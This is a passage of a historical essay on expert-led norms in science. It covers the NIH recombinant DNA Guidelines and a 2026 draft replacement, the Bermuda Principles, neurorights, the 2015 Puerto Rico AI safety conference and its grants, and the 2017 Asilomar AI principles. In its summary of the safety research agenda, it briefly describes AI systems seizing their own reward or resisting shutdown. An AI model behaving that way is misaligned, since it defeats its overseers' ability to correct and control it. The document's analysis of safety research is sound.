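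Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), deliberately broke the recombinant DNA rules. He wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. At first, UCLA's biosafety committee and its committee on human experiments each waited for the other to act. To avoid the recombinant DNA rules, Cline promised to cut the DNA into fragments before using it. In July 1980, while UCLA was still considering his proposal, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He used intact recombinant DNA but told both patients that he was not using it. UCLA rejected the proposal the day after he finished in Italy.

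Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the NIH's report on his conduct to certain new applications. Cook-Deegan considers this a fitting punishment for someone who had wanted to improve his reputation. The case also shows how widely a grant condition can apply, because the Guidelines covered molecules made with federal money even when a researcher used them abroad.

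Cook-Deegan counts two real violations in about twenty years, the one at San Francisco and Cline's, and calls the Guidelines a remarkable success. That count is a minimum. A reporter exposed the San Francisco case, and a campaign group raised the complaint against Thomas. Cline's experiments came out through gossip among blood specialists and then a story in the *Los Angeles Times*. The public did not first hear of any of these cases from a local biosafety committee.

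A later episode suggests that less visible breaches were common. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH then asked researchers running trials with the same type of virus for any reports they had failed to send. It learned of 691 serious adverse events. The Guidelines required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Most of the events probably had nothing to do with the treatment, since many of the patients were already very ill. Still, researchers had ignored a simple duty for years without the NIH noticing. Scientists seem to have followed the rules about gloves, cabinets and strains much better than the rules about reporting problems.

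### Looser rules, then a different job

The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and over the next few years it exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell of Stanford proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee weakened them further but kept them compulsory. By then they burdened most biologists so little that compliance is weaker evidence of the norm's influence than it was in 1977.

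Cook-Deegan thinks this flexibility kept scientists following the rules. He suggests they would accept a temporary slowdown but not a permanent limit on their research. He expects there would have been more breaches if the rules had been more burdensome or scientifically doubtful. A statute would have been harder to loosen, since Congress would have had to amend it.

As its original work shrank, the committee took on gene therapy. From 1984 it had a working group on the subject, which wrote more than a hundred questions that researchers had to answer before treating a patient. By the end of 1996 the committee had considered 149 proposals in public. Harold Varmus, then the NIH's director, wanted to abolish it because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the same trials. After protests he cut it from 25 members to 15 instead. In April 2019 the NIH stopped reviewing individual gene-therapy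 proposals, leaving them to the FDA and the local committees. It renamed the advisory committee and gave it the broader job of advising on new technologies.

The FDA reviews mostly in private, so the public lost some of its view of the review process in 2019, even if patients were no worse off. Cook-Deegan had argued that national review also spares a local committee from having to stand up to a famous colleague who brings in money and publicity. Cline's dealings with UCLA support that argument, although UCLA's committee eventually turned him down.

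### The draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 the NIH published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all biohazards in laboratory research, genetically modified or not. The table shows the main differences, most of them taken from a comparison by NIH (2026).

| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
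| What they cover | Recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Natural germs that make people ill, modified cells and organisms, toxins and prions |
| Modified plants | Covered | Not covered |
| Low-risk experiments that need approval | The full local committee decides | One member or a small group may decide |
| Lowering the containment level | The NIH must agree | The local committee may agree for moderate germs; the NIH must agree the first time for the most dangerous |
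| Accident reports | The public can request them | The institution must post them online |

A laboratory that grows an unmodified human virus can fall outside the current Guidelines but would come under the new policy. This change would drop the assumption, made at Asilomar in 1975, that an experiment needs special rules because it splices genes. Ephraim Anderson complained at that meeting that hardly anyone there had handled dangerous microbes.

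Much of the rest of the draft is familiar. Researchers would still estimate the risk of an experiment, match it to one of four levels of containment, and combine sealed rooms with weakened organisms. They could move an experiment down a level when the evidence allowed. Growing large volumes would still count as an added risk. Each local committee would need at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution. The draft also leaves out the deliberate release of organisms into the environment, an omission for which Jasanoff and her co-authors criticise the 1975 conference.

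The NIH would still enforce the policy through its grants, and could add conditions to an award or end it. If an institution received any NIH money, all its research of this kind would have to comply, whoever paid for it. Companies and other institutions without NIH money would remain free to ignore the policy, though the draft encourages them to follow it.

The NIH would make the riskiest decisions itself. Local committees could not approve work on a new type of organism that has no official containment level until the NIH set one. The draft counts organisms designed with the help of artificial intelligence as novel, and a mirror bacterium would presumably count too. A separate federal policy prohibits the most dangerous gain-of-function experiments, and potential cases remain paused while the NIH works out how to apply that policy, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

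The draft also tries to deal with the silence that followed the breach in San Francisco. Institutions would have to tell the NIH about an infection or a serious leak within 24 hours, or as soon as they knew of it, and keep incident reports online for at least five years. A separate national centre would collect confidential accounts of near-misses, which the NIH could not use to punish anyone unless an organism had escaped or somebody had caught an infection in the laboratory. Aviation has a similar system, on the theory that people admit more mistakes when doing so can't hurt them.

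The NIH wrote the draft through a process almost opposite to an invitation-only meeting. It held six regional listening sessions, met separately with professional societies and trade associations, and considered more than 200 comments before publishing it. Anyone could then comment on the draft until 19 October 2026. The NIH had not published a final policy by early December, and it still lists the Guidelines as the rules in force. The new policy would take effect six months after the final version is published, so the Guidelines will apply until at least the spring of 2027.

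### Did the rules make anyone safer?

Grace wrote her 2015 evaluation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI and wanted to know whether early action on an unfamiliar risk ever succeeds. She separates three questions that people often treat as one.

She says the plan mostly worked as intended. The pause held, the guests agreed on a text, the NIH adopted it, researchers built safer bacteria, and most people followed the rules. She adds that this is partly to be expected, because she chose these actions afterwards for their importance.

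Grace concludes that the accidental hazards people feared in 1975 turned out to be nearly non-existent. The organisers' precautions could still have been justified, because even a small chance of catastrophe can be reason enough to take them. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have recognised at the time that the danger was so small, and Grace leaves the question open.

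The hardest question is whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. These would remove half the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but would gain the world only about a month if it would destroy civilisation. Precautions that cut escapes a thousandfold would extend the expected wait from one month to about 83 years. Brenner had hoped for something on that scale from disabled bacteria, but Grace notes that the strains proved hardier than their designers had believed.

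She also asks whether the scientists would have stopped altogether if the evidence had looked worse. They did ban some experiments, and they could have moved others into stricter laboratories. But many of them wanted to get back to work and keep regulators out, and some thought nobody should ever restrict science, so she thinks it isn't obvious that moderate evidence of danger would have stopped them. This seems right, and we can't tell from the votes at Asilomar, because nobody there had to choose between safety and their field.

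The clearest benefit was better laboratory safety, which hardly anybody had been arguing about. Many biologists had been entering the field without training in handling germs, and the rules made them learn. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church both rank this among the conference's most important effects. Baltimore thinks there was also a drawback, because worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural germs, which he considers the more promising weapons.

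### Bermuda, 1996: the funders were in the room

In February 1996 about 50 people met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome, the full set of human DNA. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for the meeting, and its officials attended along with those from the NIH, the US Department of Energy and other public funders. The people who controlled the grants therefore helped settle the text, whereas in 1975 the guests had written one for a funder to adopt.

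Their main question was when laboratories should share their results. American policy let a group keep its data private for up to six months. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre near Cambridge and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis were already releasing their DNA sequence of a small worm as they produced it, and they wanted the same for human DNA. Sulston wrote the proposal on a whiteboard. Laboratories would release any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters automatically, preferably every day, and publish finished sequences immediately. The data would be free for anyone to use.

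The Bermuda Principles fit on a single page, and the NIH's genome centre turned them into a policy for its grants within about two months. The main publicly funded laboratories then released their data daily for years, even though this gave rivals a head start. Compliance was easy to check because anyone could see in the public database whether a laboratory had added anything. A biosafety committee has a harder job because it can't see from outside the laboratory whether someone has used the wrong plasmid.

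The funders could not enforce the Bermuda Principles on a company that didn't need their money. Celera Genomics, founded in 1998 to sequence the genome privately, used the public data but sold access to its own. When it published its sequence in 2001, it kept the data on its own website, with restrictions, instead of putting them in the public database. Celera would have had to give away what it sold to follow the Bermuda Principles, whereas drug companies had followed the NIH Guidelines because doing so protected their business.

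The Bermuda norm of daily release spread to other large sequencing projects, and a Wellcome meeting of about 40 people in Fort Lauderdale in 2003 extended it to other types of shared data. It weakened as researchers began to sequence identifiable patients, because daily release would have threatened the patients' privacy. The NIH's 2014 policy on genomic data lets researchers hold back human data for up to six months, roughly as long as American policy allowed before the Bermuda meeting.

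### The Morningside group and Chile's constitution

In May 2017 the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering brought together 25 people at Columbia University. They included neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and engineers, some from companies. They were concerned about devices that record or alter brain activity, especially in combination with AI. That November the group published its recommendations in *Nature* under four headings: privacy and consent, agency and identity, the enhancement of mental abilities, and bias. It wanted brain data to stay private unless people chose to share it, and asked governments to write "neurorights" into international agreements.

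No funder adopted the text. Yuste instead found an ally in Guido Girardi, a Chilean senator and doctor. In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution so that the law must protect brain activity and information from it. Within about four years of the meeting, the proposal had gained a far higher legal status than the NIH Guidelines have ever had.

Chile's amendment did not assign anyone to check compliance. A separate bill to fill in the details passed the Senate but stalled in the lower house. The best-known test came in August 2023, when the country's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain signals, to delete the data of a customer who had sued. That customer was Girardi, the senator who had championed the amendment. The ruling shows that the amendment has some force, but a case brought by its champion is not much evidence that companies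 changed their behaviour on their own.

It is hard to say how much the meeting contributed. Two European ethicists, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, had published a similar list of new rights a month before the group met, so the idea did not depend on the meeting. The group had a prominent scientist willing to spend years persuading politicians, which may have mattered more than the text. Colorado and California added brain data to their privacy laws in 2024, and officials can enforce those laws without waiting for a customer to sue.

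## Puerto Rico 2015: money and standing for AI safety research

The organisers of a 2015 AI conference in Puerto Rico hoped AI researchers would agree that making the technology safe was a subject worth studying. This was a more modest aim than that of the neuroscientists who met at Columbia in 2017 and wanted governments to change the law.

The conference ran from the evening of Friday 2 January 2015 until lunch on Monday. Its host, the Future of Life Institute, was less than a year old and relied on volunteers. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was its president, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for the meeting. No journalists attended. The institute describes the goal as finding research directions that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls.

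Companies had a large part in the planning. Five of the eleven scientific organisers worked for Google or Microsoft, including the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Peter Norvig, another of the five, had written the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who was also on the committee. A young researcher who could easily ignore a philosopher's worries about AI would find it harder to ignore the people whose book she had learned from.

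The programme began with jobs and the economy and moved gradually to the most awkward subject, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed whether and when anyone would build AI as capable as a person, and the organisers asked them not to discuss what such machines might do until the afternoon. The afternoon session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and its speakers included the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The last session, on law, covered how legislation could best protect "the AI industry and consumers", and Google's top lawyer sat on the panel.

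### Why researchers had avoided the subject

Many AI researchers disliked talking about the distant future because earlier generations had promised far more than they could deliver. The disappointments led to "AI winters", when the field's reputation collapsed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who works on AI, explains that this made researchers cautious, and that they preferred rigorous results to predictions. Worrying about superhuman AI meant taking seriously the kind of forecast that had embarrassed the field before. The AAAI panel of 2009 had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion, although it wanted more research.

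There was also some hostility. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the research agenda that came out of the meeting, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) report that people had called their concerns "anti-AI", and they "vigorously contest" the label.

### A letter almost anyone could sign

That January, the Future of Life Institute released the conference's four-paragraph open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which has the same title as the longer agenda. The letter first celebrates progress in AI and suggests that ending disease and poverty might be possible. It then recommends more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, or call for anyone to stop doing anything.

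More than 8,000 people signed, and the count later passed 11,000. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who became one of the best-known critics of that idea. The head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, also signed. The signatures are therefore very weak evidence of how dangerous the signatories thought AI was, but they show that prominent researchers could publicly support safety research in 2015 without much risk to their reputations.

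The longer agenda has more substance. It divides the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its specification.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't do something unwanted anyway.
- **Security:** keeping other people from manipulating it.
- **Control:** letting people correct it once it is running.

A proof about an AI system shows that if its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions, its behaviour will satisfy certain requirements. A correct proof may still not help, because the assumptions may be false or the requirements badly chosen. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. It can empty its bin onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. A better requirement would be to keep the floor clean. No proof can rule out this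 kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

The agenda then returns to the same four problems for much more capable systems. A system rewarded for good work might take control of the reward itself. A system might also resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task when it is off. Both are larger versions of the vacuum cleaner's problem, so a researcher who thought superhuman AI was a fantasy could still work on the simpler version without feeling foolish.

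Russell and colleagues argue that the chance of superhuman AI need not be high to justify some research, just as people insure their homes against fires that probably won't happen. They add that experts have been too confident before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This is a good argument for a modest research budget. But the risk of fire is also the reason for building codes, and their agenda proposes no comparable rules for AI. When they mention a ban on autonomous weapons, they ask whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough and enforce the ban.

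### Ten million dollars

On 15 January, ten days after the guests left, Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, and he agreed with them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had supported the conference and had Musk as an adviser, reported that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics and law (CSER, 2015).

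Nearly 300 teams applied to the first round of grants. In July the institute chose 37 of them, about one in eight, to share roughly $7 million over up to three years. That is an average of about $190,000 each. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, lists some of the winners:

- three projects on AI systems that learn what people want by watching them
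- a project on AI that explains its decisions
- one on how a system should behave in situations its designers never anticipated
- a study of how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial
- one on keeping the goals of superintelligent systems in line with human interests.

The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the largest known award, $1.5 million, went to a joint research centre at Oxford and Cambridge, and that a study of human control over weapons received $136,000. Katja Grace, who evaluated the 1975 Asilomar conference, received $49,310 for her project AI Impacts. Grace (2015) explains in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

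Musk contributed $6 million to the round, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed the rest. It had followed the applications closely and thought the institute would otherwise have to reject good ones. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because the institute had told finalists that cheaper projects had a better chance. It also reports that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, was somewhat under-represented. The first large competition for safety research may therefore have missed some of the people who best understood the systems that were about to become important.

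### Permission to study, or a rule to obey

The organisers wanted to establish the norm that safety is a respectable research subject, which a student can choose without damaging her career. They did not try to set a rule for developing AI, such as a requirement to pass certain tests before building anything more powerful. The institute did call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that July, but in a separate open letter (Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015)). It turned to principles for developing AI at its next conference, in 2017.

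The respectability of safety research is easy to agree on because it requires nothing of most people. A researcher with no interest in safety can carry on as before, and a company can keep building whatever it likes. People who hand out jobs and grants do have to give something up, since every place for a safety researcher is one fewer for somebody else, but this is a much smaller sacrifice than biologists made in 1975. If the agenda had included limits on AI work, I doubt DeepMind's founders would have helped to plan the event.

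AI researchers have made sacrifices to restrain one another, but through campaigns rather than expert meetings. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) describes how 50 researchers promised in April 2018 to boycott KAIST, a Korean university, over its work with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified its plans and the boycott ended. The same month, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Both campaigns had specific demands, and the people who ran them could withhold their work.

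### How much did the meeting change?

Several important organisations and papers followed the conference, and many of the people who worked on them had attended it. Many of the people involved in events just before the conference also attended.

| Date | Event | Connection with the conference |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | He spoke at the conference |
| December 2014 | Researchers on fairness in machine learning form a group | None known |
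| March 2015 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority | One of its staff attended |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI | Musk and a co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, attended |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears | Two of its six authors attended |
| August 2016 | Russell opens a safety centre at Berkeley | He helped to organise the conference |
| September 2016 | Technology companies form the Partnership on AI | Two early leaders helped to organise the conference |

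The overlap looks impressive partly because the organisers had invited people who already cared about AI's future and had the influence to act on it. Such people would probably have started some of these projects anyway. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) instead traces the field's origins from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems*, which turned their worries into five technical problems. *Concrete Problems* may still have an indirect link to the conference, because its lead author, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy review the grant applications.

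The evidence that the meeting had a direct effect is strongest for funding. Musk attended, cited the letter, and gave the institute money for the research that the guests had just recommended. But he was already worried about AI, and might have given the money to someone else if the meeting hadn't happened. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found other funding, but doubted that most would have.

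Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge centre and attended the conference, wrote a month later that this "may" be a pivotal moment. But *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) attributes the timing to recent progress in deep learning and related methods. The fairness researchers in the table offer a rough comparison. They had no gift from Musk or retreat in Puerto Rico, yet their small workshops grew into a major annual conference over the next few years. Having documented harms to work on helped them, but their success suggests that a new subject in AI could become respectable without an event like this one.

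Surveys of AI researchers show a slow change in opinion. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked roughly 350 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences whether society should give safety research a higher priority, and about half said yes. The figure was 69% in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 70% in a much larger survey in 2023. The increase may understate the shift in opinion, because the question was whether safety deserved more attention than it was getting, and by 2022 it was getting more. But most of the people contacted did not reply, nobody seems to have asked the question before Puerto Rico, and a change over seven years is hard to attribute to one weekend meeting.

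The number of people in the field shows a similar pattern. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical problems. Its model gives about 50 technical researchers for 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30, and the post's author agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 to 600 in ten years is 35% a year. However, the post's graphs show fairly slow growth until about 2020, two years after the first grants were due to end, and faster growth after that. Training researchers takes time, so some of the later growth may still trace back to 2015. The early numbers are also guesses, based partly on how many staff each organisation has now.

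Funding has also grown. The first round came to a little over $2 million a year, whereas in 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. Public funding has followed. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, a critic of the field, mentions grant programmes of around $20 million at the US National Science Foundation, but says that safety work was still not mainstream among academic computer scientists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that built its own intellectual world outside universities. Safety research seems to have become respectable inside AI companies sooner than in computer science departments.

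### A small network with a lot of money

Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre, calls Puerto Rico a "landmark event". He explains its influence through the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about their subject and want the same things from policy. Such networks tend to persuade people when an issue is new and uncertain, when they know the decision-makers, and when they are more united than their rivals. Belfield also thinks that researchers in 2015 helped to set the terms of the debate before those terms became fixed, and that governments later used them in their own AI strategies.

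Ahmed and four colleagues apply the same idea much less favourably in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with one's money and career) and in threats to humanity's long-term future have merged into one community, whose online forums, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. In the Overthink interview, Ahmed says that this community was not very big in 2022 but very well funded by philanthropies and technology billionaires. She objects that it came to define "safety" for everyone else, although other researchers had long studied harms such as wrongful arrests caused by face recognition.

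The first grant round gives this criticism some support. At least seven grant winners appear in the conference photograph. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the research agenda, helped run the competition and was a friend of an analyst involved in Open Philanthropy's decision. The head of one institute that applied shared a house with two employees of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. The conference also had no session on discrimination by algorithms.

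We know about most of these ties because Open Philanthropy published them. This openness doesn't fit well with another of Ahmed's complaints, made in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), that people in the community avoid mentioning their links to effective altruism. She was describing a later period, after far more money had arrived, and may well be right about it. Open Philanthropy also thought the review panel had judged proposals on quality and had not favoured insiders. The grants covered varied subjects, and several winners had no obvious connection with the network. But the same small group had helped to write the agenda, run the competition and pay for it, which would be a weakness even if every decision was fair.

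As a partial remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring safety researchers to publish enough of their methods and materials for outsiders to check their claims. This would help people catch bad research, but it would not give critics any say over which questions are funded.

### Did safety research speed AI up?

A harsher criticism is that the AI safety movement helped cause the race it warns about. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement, argues in the conversation with Hendrix that belief in superintelligence, as either salvation or catastrophe, inspired the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and that the profit motive alone can't explain why they founded the companies. On this view, making safety respectable also made it respectable to build the dangerous technology, as long as the builders promised to be careful.

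Some of the history fits. OpenAI was founded eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference, with safety as part of its stated purpose, and soon became one of the companies advancing AI fastest. In the institute's announcement of the grants, Tallinn compared advanced AI to a rocket, which must first be accelerated as much as possible and then also steered. Safety research has also produced useful technology. Paul Christiano, who attended the conference and led one of the winning projects, was the lead author of a 2017 paper on training AI with human judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which followed instructions and attracted enormous investment.

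The usual reply is that companies would have built powerful AI anyway. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Google bought it a year before the conference. The open letter itself says that once AI makes money, even small improvements are worth large sums and attract more investment. Christiano has argued that his work sped things up only a little, because developers would soon have found other ways to make language models useful. On this view, the same companies would have existed without the safety movement, but fewer people would have been trying to make their products safe.

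The dates show that the conference didn't start the race, but they don't settle whether it helped to produce OpenAI. If the guest list is good evidence that Puerto Rico launched the field of AI safety, as its admirers believe, it is equally good evidence that the conference helped to launch OpenAI. By 2025 OpenAI had about 3,000 employees, nearly three times as many people as the LessWrong post found in all of AI safety.

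## Asilomar 2017: the 23 AI principles and what became of them

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited about twice as many people to Asilomar as it had brought to Puerto Rico, and asked them to agree on principles for developing AI. The guests included the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI, Google co-founder Larry Page, several well-known economists, a United Nations weapons inspector and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Winners of the institute's first grants presented their work at a workshop beforehand. Talks and panels took up most of the two-and-a-half-day main conference.

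### Drafting by survey

The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed the views they found, and looked for overlaps that they could turn into principles. Before the meeting they surveyed the guests and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new list and proposed changes, including several competing versions of some principles. The organisers then asked all the guests how far they supported each version, and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

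Participants in 2017 could judge each principle separately. In that respect the procedure was fairer than the one in 1975, when Stanley Cohen complained of having to vote on wording he had not seen.

Not all the guests took the exercise seriously. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blog post by one of them, describes a lunch session spent debating "generic platitudes". People at some tables rolled their eyes, while others nearly came to blows. Bart Selman, who helped to organise the meeting, remembered calmer lunches. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), he said the usual reaction was "well of course this sounds good", and that the guests modified only some of the principles.

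### What a 90% threshold lets through

Because each clause needed 90% support, 16 of the roughly 157 guests could remove one if everyone answered the survey. The programme in Conn's account of the meeting names at least 18 speakers from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook, Apple, IBM and Baidu. People from the AI companies therefore had enough votes to remove any clause that would have seriously hurt the industry. There is no sign that they voted together, and some of them disagreed sharply about how dangerous AI was.

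The survey also weighted all guests equally, however much they had to lose. Suppose a clause would force 12 of 100 guests to give up their most profitable product, and the other 88 think it vital. The clause fails, while one that everybody mildly likes and nobody has to act on passes unanimously. To save the first clause, a drafter has to weaken it until at least two of the twelve stop objecting.

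The institute's account does not list the versions that failed, so readers have to infer the effect from those that passed. In 2015 the institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The 2017 principle is only that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". People who want such weapons could also sign that. Another principle is that AI systems should be safe, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". That qualification protects researchers who doubt that a complicated system can be proved safe, but it also lets a company decide what is feasible.

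The Capability Caution principle shows how people who disagreed could support the same sentence. It advises researchers to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because there is no consensus. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who signed the principles, took this as a reason to prepare for AI of the greatest possible ability. Dan Weld of the University of Washington, who also signed, agreed with the sentence because he objects to unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because it seemed to him to hint that superhuman AI was coming soon, an idea he considered a distraction from unemployment and terrorism.

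Each principle needed 90% support to pass, so all 23 could have passed even if every guest had rejected two of them. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the guests supported the whole list.

General wording has a respectable defence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organisers, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, as long as developers were thinking about benefit. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher, made a more interesting argument in Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017), comparing the meeting to a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would build the most powerful AI, so most people could comfortably agree that it should serve everyone. Greene wanted them on record before anyone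 had a strong selfish reason to refuse.

This is a good reason to agree early, but it only weakly supports a vague agreement, because people can easily reinterpret a vague promise once they have a selfish reason to.

### Signatures, and a resolution nobody opposed

Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed the principles, as did the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple. The text of the institute's page still gives an old total of about 3,500 signatures, but the counter above it has reached 5,720. Two critical studies, *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018), written for the Federation of German Scientists, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), both put attendance at roughly 1,000, apparently by confusing signatories with guests.

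The famous names helped the principles win support in the California legislature. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the Assembly, mentioned several of them when he described his resolution supporting the principles to Techwire, a news service that covers the state government. The Assembly adopted the resolution in June 2018, and the Senate followed on 30 August by a vote of 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). The institute announced that the state had adopted "legislation", but the resolution only expressed the legislature's support for the principles as guiding values and required nothing of companies.

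In 2023 another member introduced an almost identical resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis for legislators, lists no organisation for or against it, not even the companies that lobby hard over AI bills. It also lists two bills that would have had legal force. The Senate's appropriations committee had already shelved one, which would have created a state office for AI, and the Assembly's had shelved the other, which would have regulated automated decisions. Nothing in the analysis suggests that the principles were the reason. The resolution passed the Assembly by 74 votes to none and went to a Senate committee, the last step that Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records.

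### A critic outside and a critic inside

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar, and he refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected that they required an explanation only when an AI system caused harm or helped to decide a court case. He argued that much of what advanced AI does to people will be too subtle for them to notice, so developers should tell everyone what each system is for and how it works. Otherwise the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the ambiguous parts of the list.

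He anticipated the objection that openness would help criminals, and answered that respectable companies needed watching too, since Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software. He also thought that governments could detect dangerous projects by their heavy use of computers, electricity and data. This looks more plausible now that the largest systems need enormous data centres, though criminals can do harm with much smaller systems.

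Hibbard believed that he and two colleagues, David Hanson and Ben Goertzel, could have argued for a strong transparency principle if the institute had invited them. But the three of them would have been only about 2% of the room. Because 10% could block a clause, it was easier for critics to stop one than to add one, and companies with trade secrets had a reason to vote against a strong transparency principle.

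Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, attended and signed. He liked that the list consolidated earlier efforts instead of starting again, but his doubts were almost as serious as Hibbard's. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he asked what "beneficial" meant when most policies help some people and hurt others. He also questioned the principle that planning for risks should be "commensurate" with their expected impact. If a catastrophe is bad enough, its harm multiplied by even a tiny probability is still huge, so the principle could justify almost any expense.

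Lin also doubted that there was an AI community that principles could bind. Doctors and architects have required training, licences and professional codes, but anyone who can write code may build an AI system. He thought principles were much better than nothing but would make a poor main safeguard.

He did defend norms that are not backed by law. He told Gizmodo that the United States had never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but respected the ban because breaking it would bring condemnation. That example is weaker now, because the United States agreed in November 2024 to supply such mines to Ukraine.

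### Cutting corners on safety

Under the fifth principle, teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, and in summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results.

OpenAI made a more demanding promise in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AI as capable as people. It has never done so, though it could say that no rival has met the conditions. In April 2025 it moved in the other direction by revising its *Preparedness Framework*, the document that sets out its safety rules, to let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Although OpenAI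 promised to announce any such change publicly and to remain more careful than the rival, this provision comes close to describing the race that the fifth principle was meant to prevent.

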